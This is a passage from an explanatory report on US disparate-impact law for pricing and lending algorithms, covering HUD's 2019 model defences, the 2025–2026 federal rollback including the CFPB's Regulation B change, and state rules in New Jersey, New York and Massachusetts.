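The family would then have to propose an alternative. In the earlier example with invented proportions and prices of $6,600 and $7,200, a single price of about $6,787 would bring in the same revenue if the same people bought. That price would remove the average gap of $144. Customers in the expensive areas would save $413, and everyone else would pay $187 more. The company could object that it would lose money in New York if tutors cost more there, and that rivals would undercut it in Dallas.

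The family would need the company's cost records to answer that. American claimants are better placed than European ones to get them, because they can usually demand internal documents once a judge lets the case proceed. A strict causality requirement matters partly because it can end a case before the claimant can make that demand.

### The 2019 proposal to protect models

In August 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed three defences for companies that use models, such as a lender's risk score. A company could list the model's main inputs and show that none was a protected trait or a close substitute for one, and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as default. It could instead rely on a neutral expert who had checked the model on much the same grounds, or show that a recognised outside firm had built the model and that the company was using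 it as intended.

The first defence is attractive because a company can check a list of inputs before it uses a model, but learns about unequal effects only afterwards, perhaps from a lawsuit. However, the defence depended on the idea that a model is fair if each of its inputs is. Gillis and Spiess had already cast doubt on that idea with a simulated lender whose racial gap remained after they removed the most suspicious inputs.

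A calculation shows why checking inputs separately can fail. Suppose a model uses n yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Each fact is true of 60% of group B and 40% of group A, and within each group the facts are independent of one another. Guessing someone's group from one fact is right 60% of the time, which hardly makes it a close substitute for ethnicity. Guessing from the majority of the facts, with n odd, is right with probability

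$$P_n=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{\,n-k}$$

This is 73% for nine facts, 85% for 25 and 93% for 51. Real inputs overlap, so the figure would rise more slowly. But a lender could still truthfully say that no single input came close to revealing ethnicity, even if the model as a whole could reveal it quite well.

Critics also objected to the defence for models bought from someone else. A tenant turned down by a landlord's screening software would lose a case against the landlord, because the landlord hadn't designed it, and might have no claim against the designer, because the designer hadn't refused the tenant. Every user of a popular model could also rely on this defence, however unequal the model's effects.

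The proposal drew about 45,758 comments, according to HUD (2026). The final version, published in September 2020, replaced the three defences for models with a more general defence for policies that predict a legitimate outcome. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked that version before it took effect, and in 2023 HUD reinstated its 2013 rule, which contains no special protection for models.

### The federal reversal

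President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, goes much further than the 2019 proposal by making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" wherever outcomes differ. The Texas charity's defeat shows that this is an exaggeration, though a company may well change a lawful practice to avoid the cost of defending it.

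An executive order cannot amend a statute, so its main effect has been on agencies' own rules. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court had held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private claimants could not enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies. The repeal removes the disparate-impact test from the programmes the department funds.

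These regulations can affect formulas for distributing public money. The housing department's version forbids recipients of its money to use "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect. A city that divided a federal housing grant among districts according to each district's past spending could break that rule without collecting data about any resident. The regulations bind only recipients, so they would not have helped patients challenge the COVID-19 relief formula, which a federal department devised.

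In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and leave the subject to the courts. In August it proposed to do the same with its disparate impact rules under Title VI. HUD (2026) modelled the August notice closely on the Justice Department's. Comments closed in October, and neither proposal appears to have become final by early December. Even if both become final, the 2015 judgment will still let tenants and home buyers sue over disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, but they would lose HUD's version of the three steps and probably its help.

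Other agencies have moved faster. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July and will now treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, stopped bringing disparate impact claims in August.

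One federal rule did cover consumer prices. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, barred internet providers from offering unequal access to broadband according to race, ethnicity, religion, national origin or income, including through prices. The rule covered unintended effects but allowed differences that had genuine technical or economic reasons. Income is an unusual ground, and its inclusion would have protected people whom the EU directives leave out.

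This rule will probably not survive as a limit on unintended effects. Industry groups challenged it in a federal appeals court, which heard the case in September 2024. Brendan Carr, who voted against the rule, became the commission's chairman in January 2025, and the executive order commits the government to the opposite policy.

### Credit since July 2026

The most important change for pricing algorithms concerns loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits, and from 1977 its main regulation, Regulation B, said that Congress had intended an "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes that regulation, removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervising lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant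 Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act forbids lenders to "discriminate" but contains nothing like the employment law's phrase "otherwise adversely affect". The Federal Reserve had based the effects test on congressional committee reports, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The bureau replies that the wording of the statute matters more than a report about it.

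The 2015 housing case gives opponents a good answer. One section of the Fair Housing Act forbids businesses to discriminate in home loans. Its wording is very similar to the credit law's and does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The bureau says the Court explained this only briefly and relied on an earlier case about a law in which a neighbouring clause did mention effects, whereas the credit law has no such clause. The distinction is real, but the bureau's argument relies heavily on one neighbouring clause. One federal appeals court has held that the credit law allows disparate impact claims, and two others have assumed so without deciding.

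Judges no longer have to defer to a regulator's reading of a statute, so a borrower can still argue that the bureau is wrong. But the Act protects lenders who follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. A borrower harmed while the rule is in force might therefore convince a court that the rule is wrong and still recover nothing.

The rule still forbids lenders from using neutral criteria as deliberate proxies, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains. Three hypothetical car lenders all charge more in area 2, where more members of group B live.

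| Reason for the higher rate in area 2 | Under the old effects test | Under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| More borrowers there default | Lawful if the lender can justify it and no better alternative exists | Lawful |
| Tests showed that borrowers there accept higher rates, because few lenders will serve group B | Hard to justify | Probably lawful |
| The lender drew the boundary to charge group B more | Unlawful | Unlawful |

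The second lender's case is the most relevant to algorithms. Prince and Schwarcz would classify its rate as proxy discrimination, but nobody set out to harm group B. Learning of the gap would not necessarily make the discrimination intentional. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for military veterans, although over 98% of the state's veterans were men. It held that intent means acting because the action would disadvantage a group, and that knowing it would do so is not enough. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but lenders would surely cite it.

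The rule most affects car loans, credit cards, student loans and small business loans. Mortgages are less affected because the Fair Housing Act still covers them.

Two groups of plaintiffs are trying to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three others sued in Washington in May (NFHA, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). On 29 October the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in the Massachusetts federal court, which blocked the housing department's rule in 2020. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that they also object to two other changes in the rule they are challenging. It narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities in their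 marketing, and it prohibits some lending programmes designed to reduce racial disparities.

### Equal treatment against hidden bias

The best argument against disparate impact is that it pushes organisations to treat individuals differently by race. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B, so that B's approval rate is 75% of A's. Approving three more of every 100 applicants from B would raise that figure to 80%. The easiest way to do this is to approve three who narrowly missed the standard while still rejecting applicants from A with the same scores, who would then be denied loans because of their race.

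In a similar case, New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The city said it feared a disparate impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who would have been promoted. HUD argues more broadly that an organisation cannot assess its risk of liability without analysing its results by race, which may tempt it to adjust them.

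Defenders answer that the three steps do not require equal results. A lender with a good reason for its rule wins unless there is a better rule, and the better rule would apply to everyone. In comments reported by the CFPB, opponents of the change noted that the bureau gave no examples of lenders using race to avoid liability. They added that approving one person's loan need not mean refusing another's, whereas promoting one employee usually means passing over another. One supporter of the change replied that there is no clear evidence that disparate impact law improves access to credit.

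The objection about quotas is much weaker against a profile-free system. A shop that replaces two delivery prices with one needs no information about any customer's ethnicity, and next-door neighbours pay the same as each other before and after the change. A shop that uses a census map to redraw its delivery areas until both groups pay the same average price is a harder case. It would still treat neighbours alike except at the boundaries, but it would choose those boundaries because of race.

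Supporters of disparate impact argue that intent is hard to prove and that harm can occur without it. For example, an investigator looking for a hostile motive behind the American software that passed over sick Black patients would have found none, although a better measure of illness was available.

Intent is even harder to find when an algorithm learns prices by trial and error. Employees may not have considered how the prices affect a given group, so there may be no email or meeting to uncover. A law that requires intent also gives companies a reason not to check for gaps between groups, because a record showing that managers knew of a gap could only help a claimant. If the concern is quotas, it would make more sense to forbid adjustments by race, as American law largely does already, and keep the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

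### States that keep the test

States have their own discrimination laws, which a federal agency cannot repeal. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that existing civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to Smith (2026), *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

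New Jersey has gone furthest. On 15 December 2025, five days after the Justice Department's repeal, the state adopted a detailed disparate impact rule for employment, housing, home lending, contracting and public accommodations. New Jersey counts shops as public accommodations, so the rule can apply to ordinary retail prices.

The state's law on grocery prices does not restrict the chain with two cereal prices, but the disparate impact rule partly fills this gap. Under that rule, a customer could argue that the price difference between the chain's shops hurts one ethnic group more than others, and the chain might have to justify it.

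The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule on 3 September 2026. Under the rule, according to the complaint, claimants may rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). In housing and home lending, the business must also prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas the third step of the usual test requires the claimant to prove that one does.

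These points matter for location-based prices because outsiders often have only census figures. They would also make it much easier to start a case over a trivial gap. The association argues that lenders could protect themselves only by taking race into account, which federal law forbids. It cites a provision under which an interest in diversity can by itself justify a challenged practice. That provision looks vulnerable, but a court could strike it and leave the rest of the rule in place.

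New York has no single equivalent. New York City's human rights law covers disparate impact by sellers of goods and services, but a claim against The Princeton Review might have failed because the company charged the same price throughout the city. A claimant would have had to persuade a judge to compare the city with other places.

New York State's regulator issued guidance for insurers in 2024 that resembles the three steps. An insurer should check whether its model has a disproportionate effect on a protected group, then whether there is a legitimate explanation, and then whether another variable or method would have a smaller effect. The insurer must do this before anyone complains, so finding a disparity does not depend on customers, who see only their own premiums.

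Massachusetts applied similar ideas to a lender in July 2025. Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general about its automated lending decisions. One claim was that Earnest put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the cohort default rate as an input, which is the share of a college's former students who default on their loans.

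A college's default rate works much like a postcode. Suppose 12% of one college's former students default and 4% of another's. Two nurses, one from each college, with the same salary, savings and repayment record would get different scores because of how other former students had behaved. If Black students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates, they will get worse scores on average, even though the default rate contains no information about an applicant except which college they attended.

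Earnest could have argued that the college's rate helps to predict default. Because it already had each applicant's income and credit history, the strength of that argument depended on how much accuracy it would lose without the rate. The attorney general alleged that the company had not tested its models for unequal effects, which meant it could not say. The settlement requires Earnest to run such tests, and the federal credit rule does not release it from that promise to the state.
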